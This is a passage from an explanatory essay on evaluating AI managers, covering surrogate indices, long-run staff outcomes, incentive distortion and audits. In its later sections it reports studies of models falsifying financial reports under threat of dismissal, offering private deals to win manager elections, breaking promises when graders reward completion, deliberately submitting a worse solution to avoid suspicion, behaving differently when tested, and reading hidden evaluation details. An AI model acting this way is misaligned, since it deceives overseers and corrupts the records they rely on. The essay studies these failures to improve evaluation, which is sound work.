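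An evaluator can check a simulation by cutting off a real shop's records at some date, simulating the following month under the manager who was actually in charge, and comparing the result with what the staff did. This is a useful minimum, but a simulation can pass by predicting that everyone carries on as before, and it also has to predict what changes when the manager changes. A better check uses a randomised trial in which two groups of human staff work under different managers. The evaluator simulates both groups before seeing the results, then compares the predicted difference between them with the real one. A simulation that passes in several such trials would be a reasonable way to screen new managers for similar shops and similar decisions. Testing whether it can predict the effects of dismissals would require trials with enough dismissals to learn from, and few companies will have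 those.

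## What can be judged before long-run results arrive?

An owner can rarely wait two years before deciding whether to keep an AI manager, and simulated employees are least reliable for outcomes that take that long. The remaining option is to measure something early in real teams and use it to predict the later result. Statisticians call this early measurement a surrogate.

### Effects that outlast the manager

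Some of a manager's most important effects take a long time to appear. Staff who miss training this spring can still do their current work, and the harm may only show later. An unhappy employee may need months to find another job and resign. A manager who notices that a salesperson would make a better buyer has to arrange the move before anyone benefits.

Minni (2025), in *Making the Invisible Hand Visible*, measured how slow these effects can be. She followed more than 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers at a consumer goods multinational for ten years. To identify good managers without using the results of the workers she was studying, she picked the "high-flyers", the 26% of middle managers who reached that rank by age 30. The firm regularly moves middle managers between teams to broaden their experience, and Minni found no sign that high-flyers went to teams that were already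 doing better.

She then compared workers who went from an ordinary manager to a high-flyer with workers who went from one ordinary manager to another. Both groups changed managers, so the disruption of the change cancels out. Seven years later, the workers who had gained a high-flyer had made 40% more sideways moves between jobs and earned 13% more. A one-year trial of these managers would have been too short to detect the extra moves, which became statistically detectable only after about 15 months, or the extra promotions to management, which became detectable only after three years.

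Managers stay with a team for about two years on average, so much of the benefit appeared after the high-flyer had left. Workers who went from a high-flyer to an ordinary manager did no worse over the next five years than those who went from one high-flyer to another. Minni attributes this to good managers helping people into jobs that suit them, which a later manager doesn't undo. If high-flyers had mainly made people work harder, the benefit should have faded once those managers left.

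The direction of the effect on pay is more certain than its size. Minni (2024), an earlier version of the study, put the gain at 30%. The firm's pay records also start only in 2016, while most of the manager changes happened between 2011 and 2013. Most workers therefore have no pay record from before the change, and the evidence that the two groups had followed the same trend until then comes from their salary grades.

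### From test scores to adult earnings

In two papers published in 2014, Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff examined whether early results can stand in for late ones, though they studied teachers rather than managers. They scored teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved in a year, then used tax records to follow more than a million children into adulthood. Having a teacher one standard deviation better for one year raised earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%. This gain is small for one pupil, but they calculated that replacing one of the worst 5% of teachers with an average one would add about $250,000 to the lifetime income of a class.

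Good teachers' effect on test scores faded to about a quarter within four years, but their pupils went on to earn more as adults. The teachers had apparently given them something that later tests didn't pick up. An evaluator who tracked only four years of scores would have concluded that most of the benefit had gone.

Jesse Rothstein reported in 2017 that when teachers in North Carolina changed schools or grades, the pupils' preparedness tended to change too. He concluded that the teachers' scores were moderately biased and that the long-run results depended too much on the choice of control variables to support strong conclusions. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied that this pattern is largely an artefact, because pupils' earlier scores also help determine the estimates of teacher quality, so Rothstein's check would indicate bias even if there were none.

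The reply is more convincing for test scores than for earnings. The earnings estimate relies on adjusting statistically for differences between pupils, so the better teachers may have had pupils who would have earned slightly more anyway. Even if the estimate is right, it took well over a decade to obtain, and it shows only that teachers who raise scores in the usual ways also tend to raise earnings.

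### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for predicting a long-term effect from several early measures combined. Suppose a chain of shops has finished a three-month trial of an AI manager and wants to estimate the AI's effect on profit two years from now. The method combines data from the trial with older records from shops whose later profit is already known.

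| | Manager (W) | Features before the start (X) | Early measures (S) | Profit two years later (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial (E) | Known | Known | Known | Not yet known |
| Older records (O) | Not needed | Known | Known | Known |

The chain first uses the older records to work out what later profit to expect from a shop with given early measures and features. This prediction is the surrogate index:

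μ(s, x) = average Y among older records with S = s and X = x

It then calculates the index for every shop in the trial and compares the two groups. If a lottery decided which shops got the AI, then

predicted long-run effect = average μ(S, X) under the AI − average μ(S, X) under human managers

The prediction equals the true long-run effect, apart from noise, if three assumptions hold. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", | means "among shops with the same", and P indicates whether a shop comes from the trial or the older records.

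- Unconfoundedness: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, within the trial. Among shops with the same starting features, which manager a shop got has nothing to do with how it would have performed under either one.
- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X, within the trial. Once the early measures are known, knowing which manager the shop had gives no further information about its later profit. Every lasting effect of the manager has to show up in S.
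- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X. A shop in the trial and a shop in the older records with the same early measures and features can expect the same later profit.

A lottery guarantees unconfoundedness but doesn't ensure that the other two assumptions hold. Surrogacy is hard to satisfy. Minni estimated that sideways moves accounted for 64% of the pay gain from working under a high-flyer, so an evaluator who used those moves as the only surrogate would miss about a third of the effect. Athey and colleagues also prove that the chain can't use the two samples to tell whether the assumptions are false, so it has to wait for the long-run results to find out.

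### A test against known results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training programme for welfare recipients in California whose long-run results were already known. In a randomised trial in Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They hid the later Riverside results and built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares its predictions with those of a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

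| Quarters of data used | Effect so far, in points | Surrogate index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the simpler method gave almost double the true figure because the programme's effect shrank over time. The test was slightly easier because those six quarters are also part of the nine-year average. For the remaining 30 quarters alone, the index implies an effect of about 5.0 points, still close to the true effect of about 5.3.

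In the first row, however, the index used one quarter of data and gave 1.1 points, which was badly wrong despite a standard error of only 0.3. The standard error covers chance variation in the data but not the possibility that the early measures miss something. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough because they already had the long-run results. They hope researchers will build a library showing which early measures have worked for which kinds of programme, but no such library exists for managers.

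They also used the hidden results to check the assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable from about the fifth quarter, but comparability did not hold. With six quarters of data, people in Riverside had later employment about one point lower than people elsewhere with the same early records and backgrounds. The index could still do well because comparing treated and untreated people within Riverside cancels out any difference that affects everyone there equally.

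Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Nearly all of the index's apparent precision therefore comes from that assumption.

### When cancelling training looks like good management

A missing measure can give the prediction the wrong sign. In an invented example, an AI manager cancels all staff training and has staff spend the hours serving customers. Output this quarter rises by 5 units, but the staff's average score on a skills test is 10 points lower than it would have been with the training.

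In the chain's older records, shops with one more unit of output in a quarter had 0.8 more units two years later. An index based on output alone therefore predicts a long-run gain of 0.8 × 5 = 4 units.

But most of the 0.8 reflected differences in skills. In those records, shops with one more unit of output also tended to score one point higher on skills. With skills held constant, an extra unit of output now adds only 0.2 units later. The extra point of skill adds the other 0.6.

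| Early measure | Effect of cancelling training | Weight, output only | Weight, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output this quarter | +5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Skills test | −10 | – | 0.6 |
| Predicted effect on output in two years | | +4 | −5 |

The AI manager broke the usual link between output and skill, so its index score included credit for skills it was eroding. If the chain relied on the index based on output alone, it would install this manager everywhere.

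Adding a skills test solves the problem only if the older records include test scores and cover some shops with high output and low skills. If every human manager ran the same training, output and skill may have moved together too closely for the chain to estimate a separate weight for each. The chain also has to anticipate the need to measure skills. A manager could also raise output by exhausting the staff or putting off repairs, and each of these needs its own early measure.

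### How often early results mislead

Companies that run thousands of online experiments a year have a lot of experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

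That is only moderately reassuring for managers, because two months is far too short to detect most of the effects Minni found. The exceptions also closely resemble cancelled training. Facebook switched off some of its rules against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When Facebook sent people fewer and more relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. Reversals seem most likely when a change sacrifices quality for immediate activity, which managers can do in many ways. A new way of assigning tasks probably carries less of this risk than a cut in training.

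The specialists also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome they cared about. This is compatible with the Californian test, where that method was off by almost a factor of two but got the sign right, because the specialists mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the right decision. The sign may be enough for an owner choosing between two equally expensive managers, but an owner deciding whether an AI manager is worth its cost also needs the size of the effect.

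*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that Netflix gains more from running extra short experiments than it loses in reliability by forgoing long ones. A company can accept that trade-off when it makes thousands of small decisions and most mistakes do little harm. It is harder to accept when choosing a manager, because that is a single large decision and much of the harm from a bad choice falls on the staff.

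Early measures can mislead even when they capture everything the manager does. A shop on a busy street has high sales both this quarter and next year, mainly because of the street. If the records don't show how busy each street is, an index will treat this quarter's sales as the cause of next year's. A manager who raises sales by extending opening hours for one quarter will then get credit for future sales that don't happen. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains why such hidden causes make an index overestimate long-run effects and can even reverse their sign. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the radio service Pandora, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, predictions from ordinary records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

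Specialists therefore prefer to learn the link between early and late results from past experiments, where random assignment caused the early differences. This requires at least as many long experiments as there are early measures in the index. Hardly any long experiments exist for AI managers, so even the first two or three would be very valuable.

### Signs learned under human managers

The older records for an AI manager's index come almost entirely from teams with human managers, so comparability is especially doubtful. Suppose that in those records, teams whose manager answered messages within an hour lost 10% of their staff in a year, and other teams lost 25%. An AI manager answers everything within seconds, so the index predicts a loss of 10%. But a human manager who replies quickly probably has time for the staff and cares about their problems. If the AI's instant replies don't solve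 anything, its teams may lose 25% or more.

Leniency could mislead in the same way. A low rate of early resignations under a human manager usually indicates a healthy team. Under a manager as lenient as Luna, it may mean that the least reliable employees have no reason to leave and their colleagues have not yet lost patience.

Athey and colleagues' formula for this bias can help in choosing early measures. The bias depends on how wrong the old link between early measures and long-run results is for the new teams, and on how easily one can tell from the early measures which manager a team had. Reply times make this almost certain, since no human manager answers every message within seconds. There are also no older records of teams that got such fast replies, so predictions from the index would be extrapolations. Measures of the staff's own condition, such as skills tests, plans to stay, and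 whether a reported problem was solved, are probably safer. Their links to long-run results could also change under an AI manager, and would weaken further if the AI deliberately pursued the early measures.

If the AI manager stays in charge, a surrogate index built on three months of data can capture what those months did to the team, but not the effects of decisions the manager makes over the next 21 months. For example, the index can't reflect the AI starting to cancel training in month five. Sigerson and colleagues point out that any permanent change violates the surrogacy assumption for this reason.

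### When the version is gone before its results arrive

AI managers often have the opposite problem. An owner may replace a version before an evaluator can judge its slower effects, as has probably happened with Luna.

The late verdict still matters to the workers, whose skills and careers may bear the marks of a manager that no longer runs. Whether it helps the owner choose the next version depends on how similar successive versions are. If versions differ about equally from one generation to the next, a reasonable prediction is

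best guess for the new version = average + c × r × (old version's score − average)

where the average is taken over all versions, r is the reliability of the old version's score, and c is the correlation between the true effects of successive versions. Suppose the old version scored 6, the average is 2, r is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The best guess for the new version is then 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.6. If c is zero, the best guess is 2, however carefully the evaluator measured the old version.

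Nobody can estimate c well from two or three upgrades, so the evaluator has to judge it from what caused the old version's results. The verdict on the old version probably carries over if staff left because the handbook set impossible targets and the new version inherits the handbook, but probably not if they left because the old model kept forgetting their requests and the new one has a better memory. Replaying saved decisions can also help. If the two versions choose differently in a third of the situations that seemed important, the old verdict is weak evidence about the new version.

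An owner who plans to install every new version can evaluate the whole sequence of versions together. The owner chooses some shops by lottery to get an AI manager, upgrades it whenever a better model comes out, and keeps human managers in the rest. Comparing the two groups after two years gives the overall effect of the sequence. Sigerson and colleagues describe experiments with evolving treatments like this and note that it is hard to isolate the effect of each change. But the owner does not plan to use one version for two years, so the effect of the sequence is closer to what they need to know. That effect is a good guide to the next two years only if future upgrades bring similar changes.

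Evaluators can also use late results from a retired version to test the index. If the early measures correctly predicted turnover under two earlier versions, there is some reason to trust them for a third. This evidence comes from AI-managed teams, which partly solves the problem of relying on records from human managers.

### Following hires into the job

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a large trial of AI in personnel work that followed people beyond the first result. The trial covered 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A lottery assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire, so the AI replaced only one part of a manager's work.

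Job offers went to 9.73% of applicants sent to the AI interviewer and 8.70% of those sent to a human. The extra offers alone could have meant that AI interviews made weak applicants look good. But applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to have one that lasted at least a month. A later version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

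These figures don't show that people hired after an AI interview stay longer once they start. Among those who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be employed a month later, so about the same share of starters in each group must have lasted the month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* applies the second figure to people who had already started, which would be a stronger result than the paper's. The comparison among people who accepted offers is also less reliable than the main one, because the type of interview affected who got an offer.

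The trial is still a good reason to measure later outcomes instead of asking experts to predict them. According to Chicago Booth, about half of the firm's recruiters had expected worse retention after AI interviews. The main limit is that a month is a short time in a job, so the trial doesn't show whether these hires were still employed, or performing well, a year later. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) adds that the trial covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

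### Planning the follow-up

The evaluator should fix the follow-up date before the trial begins, because the estimated effect can depend heavily on it. In Riverside, the average effect over the first six quarters was almost twice the average over nine years. An evaluator who chooses the date afterwards can also find effects that don't exist. If a manager has no effect and the evaluator checks eight independent quarterly results, there is a 34% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

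Jabarian and Henkel's plan for their trial, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, named retention as an outcome but didn't say when they would measure it. They reported it at one month. There is little reason to suspect that they chose that period because of the result it gave, since the recruitment firm already used it as a standard, but specifying it in the plan would have ruled out that possibility.

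Three months may be enough to judge punctuality, but judging resignations and skills probably takes at least a year, and judging the quality of hires takes a year from the day they start. An owner can act on the early results as long as the decision is easy to reverse and the later measurements still go ahead.

The chain also needs a comparison group that stays on the old arrangement until the final date. This group can be the smaller one. If the chain has 100 shops and keeps 20 on the old arrangement instead of 50, the standard error is only 25% larger, and the other 80 can have the new manager. Using human managers in the comparison shops, or a model whose weights the chain can download and run itself, avoids the risk that a provider withdraws the old version too soon.

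Finally, the evaluator should keep following people who leave. The Californian study did this with government employment records, and the study of teachers did it with tax records. A company's files stop on an employee's last day. Suppose eight of ten workers stay and earn $20 an hour, while two leave. If those two find jobs at $28, the ten earn $21.60 on average, but if they find no work, the average is $16. The average in the company's files is $20 in both cases. The chain can ask staff at the start of the trial for permission to contact them later, and offer a small payment for each reply so that the answers don't come only from people who are doing well.

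Before the late results arrive, the evaluator should write down what the surrogate index predicts. If the index predicted a gain of 4 and the shops lost 5, the chain knows that its early measures left out something important, and can look for it before using the index to judge the next version.

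## Can a manager score well while managing badly?

A manager can score well while managing badly because owners can't measure everything a manager does, and managers have a lot of influence over the figures owners do measure. This can happen without dishonesty, since a manager that cancels training to raise this quarter's output may only be doing what the owner asked.

### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

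Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how a reward for one task affects the others. In an invented example based on their model, a shop manager on a fixed wage is content to work ten hours a week. The manager doesn't mind how to split them between promoting sales, which the owner can measure, and training staff, which the owner can't. The shop needs both:

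value to the owner = hours on sales × hours on training

| Manager's pay | Hours on sales | Hours on training | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Fixed wage plus a bonus for sales | 14 | 0 | 0 |

On a fixed wage, the manager is willing to divide the time equally between selling and training if the owner asks. With a bonus on sales, every hour of training costs the manager money, so the manager works longer and trains nobody. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the owner should pay no bonus in a case like this, even if the sales figures are perfectly accurate.

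The conclusion is milder if work on one task only partly displaces work on the other. Ignoring the risk that a bonus imposes on the manager, the best bonus for an extra hour's worth of sales work is

best bonus = value of an hour on sales − d × value of an hour on training

where d is the training time the manager gives up for each extra hour on sales. Suppose an hour on sales is worth $40 to the owner and an hour of training $60. If d is 0.5, the best bonus is $10. If d is 1, the formula gives −$20. A manager could collect a negative bonus by turning customers away, so the owner should pay none.

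Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov (2021) found this kind of trade-off among real managers in a field experiment. The chief executive of a large retail chain asked a random group of store managers to do what they could to stop employees from quitting. Quits fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, and fell again after a reminder. The managers spent more time on staff matters and less on customer service. Sales didn't change, so the request seems to have been worthwhile, but a score based only on quits would not have shown the reduced attention to customers.

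Other kinds of pressure have the same effect on an AI manager as a bonus has on a human one. A developer can train a model to raise sales, and an owner can instruct it to, or try ten versions and keep the one with the highest sales. The model may work fast enough to plan both sales and staff training, but each hour its staff spend in training is an hour they can't spend with customers.

### Hiring, refusing and recording

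A worker can raise a score mainly by working harder or neglecting unmeasured work, while a manager can also change who is on the team, which jobs the team accepts and what goes into the records.

Suppose two teams in the same company each have four workers, who produce 6, 10, 10 and 14 units a day. If one manager trades the team's weakest worker for the other team's strongest, the first team's average rises from 10 to 12 and the second's falls to 8. The manager looks 20% better, but the company has gained nothing. Recruiting a strong worker from outside the company should count in the manager's favor, because spotting talent is part of the job, but the evaluator should subtract any extra wages from the value of the extra output. For a manager of subagents, the equivalent of hiring at a higher wage is calling a more expensive model.

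Refusing work can also raise a success rate. Suppose two managers are each offered 60 easy jobs and 40 hard ones. Manager A accepts everything and completes 54 easy jobs and 20 hard ones, a success rate of 74%. Manager B refuses the hard jobs and completes 51 easy ones, a success rate of 85%, even though B completes 23 fewer jobs and does worse on the easy ones. Counting refusals as failures reduces B's rate to 51%, but it would also penalise a manager for turning down a job that was illegal or certain to lose money, so someone else needs to check a sample of the refusals.

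Managers often write the records that owners use to judge them. Luna's incomplete log of one worker's late arrivals made the shop look more punctual than it was. That was probably forgetfulness, but models have also falsified records knowingly. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four models each acted as a company's financial manager, calculated its annual results from raw data and reported them to the board. Their instructions warned that repeated losses would lead to dismissal and indicated that the reports might go unchecked. All four reported correctly every time in the two profitable years, so they could do the job, but models falsified some of the later reports. Accurate reports from good years are therefore weak evidence of a manager's honesty.

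A team can also break a rule without anyone writing a false record. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built a simulated company in which five AI agents, with roles such as support and billing, deal with the same customer in turn. Each can pay compensation up to its own limit. To use invented figures, if each agent pays $40 under a limit of $50, the customer gets $200 even though the company's overall cap is $100. The customer service task still counts as complete, so a manager scored on completed tasks would look good, and the overspending would appear only in the payment ledger.

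### What subordinates' ratings can show

Staff see much of what the owner's figures leave out, so asking them about their manager is an obvious check. *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards* (Hoffman and Tadelis, 2018) studied such ratings at a large American technology company with thousands of managers. Employees answered six questions, including whether their manager set clear expectations, coached them, supported their careers and deserved their trust. A manager's rating was the share of staff who answered favourably, averaged across the questions. About 95% of employees responded.

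The ratings were noisy. A manager who scored 10 points above another in one year scored only 3.7 points higher, on average, in the next. Hoffman and Tadelis therefore used each manager's rating in one survey to correct for noise in the other, since most of the noise should differ between surveys. After this correction, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a 35% lower chance that an employee would leave in a given month, compared with 11% before it. The corrected difference in that chance between managers at the 10th and 90th percentiles was about 60%.

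Better managers probably caused at least part of this difference. The pattern also appeared among new employees, who had no part in their manager's earlier rating, and when managers moved between locations or types of work, though some of these estimates were imprecise. Most of the benefit came 7 to 12 months after employees got a new manager, so a three-month trial would have missed it.

The ratings were much less informative about other results. Employees of highly rated managers didn't consistently get better performance reviews, larger pay rises, more promotions or more patents. The company still rewarded these managers. A manager rated at the 90th percentile was more than three times as likely to be promoted in a given month as one at the 10th. The rewards may have been worth the cost, because Hoffman and Tadelis estimate that the savings in hiring costs alone came to about 5% of the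 team's salaries. But an owner needs other evidence to judge whether a team is productive.

Hoffman and Tadelis point out that ratings also exclude people who have already left. A manager's rating can therefore rise because critics resign, just as average output can rise when slower workers leave. High ratings can also precede worse results. Hoffman and Tadelis cite a 2010 study by Scott Carrell and James West, in which teachers with better student evaluations tended to raise their students' current achievement but lower their later achievement.

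The greater danger with an AI manager is that a developer will train it on staff ratings, or that an owner will use them to choose between versions. A manager that grants every request, as Luna and Mona did with leave, may be popular until colleagues get tired of covering for absences, which may not happen until after the survey has ended.

Ratings from AI workers may be even less reliable. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five AI agents decided how much to contribute to a shared pot and periodically elected a manager, who could reward or punish the others. Two of the six models tested offered private deals to win or keep the post when it had no salary, and five did when it had one. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections.

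Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Making deals also doesn't prove bad management, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often made deals and the groups it managed were among the highest earning. But when a manager can offer its raters favours, a good rating may reflect the favours as much as the management. Evaluators should at least not let subagents rate a manager that runs on the same model.

### A pay cut that workers accepted

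Staff may also fail to object when a manager treats them worse. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Mengchen Dong and colleagues randomly assigned workers in a Minecraft workplace to different kinds of manager. The workers had three ten-minute attempts at making an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, the manager graded them beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them 0, 20 or 50 cents.

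| Manager | Average pay per attempt | Perceived fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| AI using rules written by people | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| AI trained on people's ratings of videos | 11 cents | Both lower |

The rule-based AI paid workers about 40% less than human managers did, with no detectable loss of motivation or perceived fairness. Its grades were lower mainly because it rated only 1% of attempts as advanced, while human managers rated 46% that way. Workers tended to feel unfairly treated when a human manager graded them below their own assessment of their skill. This reaction was weaker under the rule-based AI, perhaps because people don't take a low grade from a program as a sign of disrespect.

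An owner who relied on a staff survey to detect mistreatment would have seen nothing wrong with the rule-based AI. The survey did register the second AI's 60% cut, but the owner could have found both cuts by looking at the payroll.

Employees in an ordinary job would probably be less accepting. The payments were bonuses on top of a fixed fee, and the experiment lasted about 40 minutes. The workers couldn't talk to one another, so nobody could find out that people under human managers were earning more. It is also unclear how much of the cut was unfair, because nobody had an objective measure of each worker's skill, and the human managers may have been generous.

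### How much should workers' enjoyment count?

If a manager saves money by paying less, whether it is managing well depends on whose interests count, and by how much. Even ordinary decisions about who does what involve weighing those interests. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people and 21 language models to play a manager assigning special projects to either a human employee or an AI system. For each project, the researchers told them which worker was likely to be more accurate and how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work.

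Collins and colleagues used the choices to estimate how heavily each side counted:

exchange rate = weight on accuracy / weight on enjoyment

When the instructions didn't mention how important the project was, people's exchange rate was about 3.5. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the project therefore had to be about 35 points more enjoyable, on a scale that went up to 100, before people were as likely to give it to the employee. They gave more weight to sparing the employee an unpleasant project than to providing a pleasant one. The exchange rate also rose with the stakes:

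| Importance of the project | People's exchange rate | Enjoyment needed to offset a 10-point gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 30 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 40 |
| High | 6.11 | 61 |

Like people, the models gave accuracy more weight as the stakes rose, but most shifted far more. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes 19 gave it less. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, never traded accuracy for enjoyment on a high-stakes project.

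This doesn't show that those five would be bad managers. The people in the study were Americans recruited online, the accuracy they gave up was an imaginary company's, and there is no reason to treat their average as the correct answer. But an owner who scores managers only on accuracy in effect sets the weight on enjoyment to zero. An owner who hasn't thought about the weighting leaves it to the model, and it may change with the next upgrade.

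"Managing well" therefore needs a stated weighting of output, cost and workers' interests:

score = value of output − cost + w × workers' interests

Suppose manager A makes $3,000 a month more than manager B after costs, but staff under B rate their work 20 points higher. The managers are equally good if w, the monthly value the owner places on each point, is $150. A is better by $1,000 a month if w is $100, and B is better by the same amount if w is $200. The owner should choose w before seeing the results, because afterwards they could easily pick a weight that favours the more profitable manager. Some interests, including lawful pay and rest breaks, should be fixed limits that can't be traded for profit. If the owner doesn't name a weight, the evaluator can report the break-even value, here $150, and let readers judge.

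### When the model has learned what the test rewards

Even a well-chosen score can stop being informative if developers use it in training. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can produce reward-seeking, in which a model does what it predicts the grader will reward instead of what its developers intend. A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

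Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to distinguish them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. Half the copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other half learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, when breaking the promise would let it complete the task.

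| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's good behaviour depended much more than the early version's on what it thought the grader wanted. An evaluator who ran only a test that seemed to reward honesty would have judged the late version more trustworthy, because it broke its promise in 9% of runs, compared with 24% for the early version. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed by falsifying reports to a regulator. Managers have many similar opportunities.

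The versions of o3 in this study had no safety training, so an AI manager on sale today may well be more honest. The evidence for growing reward-seeking was also mixed on some of the other tasks. But newer models have shown related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite the evaluator METR, whose 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its highest detected cheating rate for a public model on one standard setup. They also cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model obtained a task's correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An evaluator who looks only for implausibly good results would miss that kind of cheating.

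Models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour because of it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. When they described the grader's preference in the instructions instead, some models treated it as a trap and did what they thought the evaluators wanted. A trial of an AI manager has the same weakness if the shop is obviously artificial or the manager knows when the trial will end. The manager may then behave well only until the trial is over.

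### Remedies and what they cost

The most useful precaution is to have someone other than the manager record the outcomes. Sales can come from the till, pay from the payroll and lateness from a door-lock log that the manager can't edit. Ma and colleagues used the payment ledger, not the agents' own reports, to decide whether the team had kept to the cap. This takes little work where records already exist. It takes more for matters such as the quality of coaching, where an outsider has to interview staff, and the interviews can take up staff time.

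The evaluator also has to keep the manager from accessing the measures. *CausalGame* (2026) tests whether agents can work out causes by experimenting, but some agents examined the simulator's interface instead. Across the 13 models affected by a leak, 20% to 62% of final reports contained the name of a hidden scenario. The researchers masked the name and removed the agents' access to the simulator's settings. An AI manager with access to the company's files could find the evaluator's plan in much the same way.

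Keeping a measure out of training is harder, because almost any use of it turns it into a target. If the owner tries 20 versions of the manager and keeps the one that does best on a secret staff survey, the survey has started to shape the manager, even though no version has seen it. An owner could use one set of measures to choose and improve the manager and reserve another for a final check. But then the developer can't learn from the reserved measures, and the owner has to replace them after a few rounds. The manager should still know the goal, such as treating staff fairly, but not how the owner measures it.

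Random audits can find false records without checking everything. If an auditor checks a share p of the records at random and m of them are false, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^m

Checking a random 5% of records gives a 64% chance of catching a manager that has falsified 20, but only a 23% chance if it has falsified five. Random audits are better at catching repeated falsification than rare but serious lies, so the auditor should also check every dismissal and large payment. If there are 2,000 records a month and each takes half an hour to audit, checking 5% takes 50 hours. The auditor should choose the records after the work is finished, so that the manager can't behave differently in the cases under review, and should take them from a copy the manager can't alter. A reward-seeking manager might behave well because it expects audits, so they should continue even after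 a clean first year.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another, then rewarding results only in the first. This is easier with AI managers than with people, because a second agent costs little. One agent could handle sales promotions and the other training, with no sales target for the second. But both need the same employees' time, and whoever divides it between them faces the original problem. A simpler option is to restrict what the manager can do, for example by fixing a minimum number of training hours and requiring a person to approve pay cuts. A good manager then loses the freedom to make sensible exceptions.

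Finally, the evaluator should report several outcomes separately, alongside any combined score. Listing profit, pay, training hours, departures and staff ratings side by side would reveal both the cancelled training and the pay cut in the Minecraft experiment. Separate outcomes often don't give a clear winner, and the evaluator should name the main ones in advance, as with the follow-up date, and for the same reason. The list will also be incomplete, so it makes sense to ask experienced shop managers beforehand what they would neglect if they had to hit those targets, and to measure that too.
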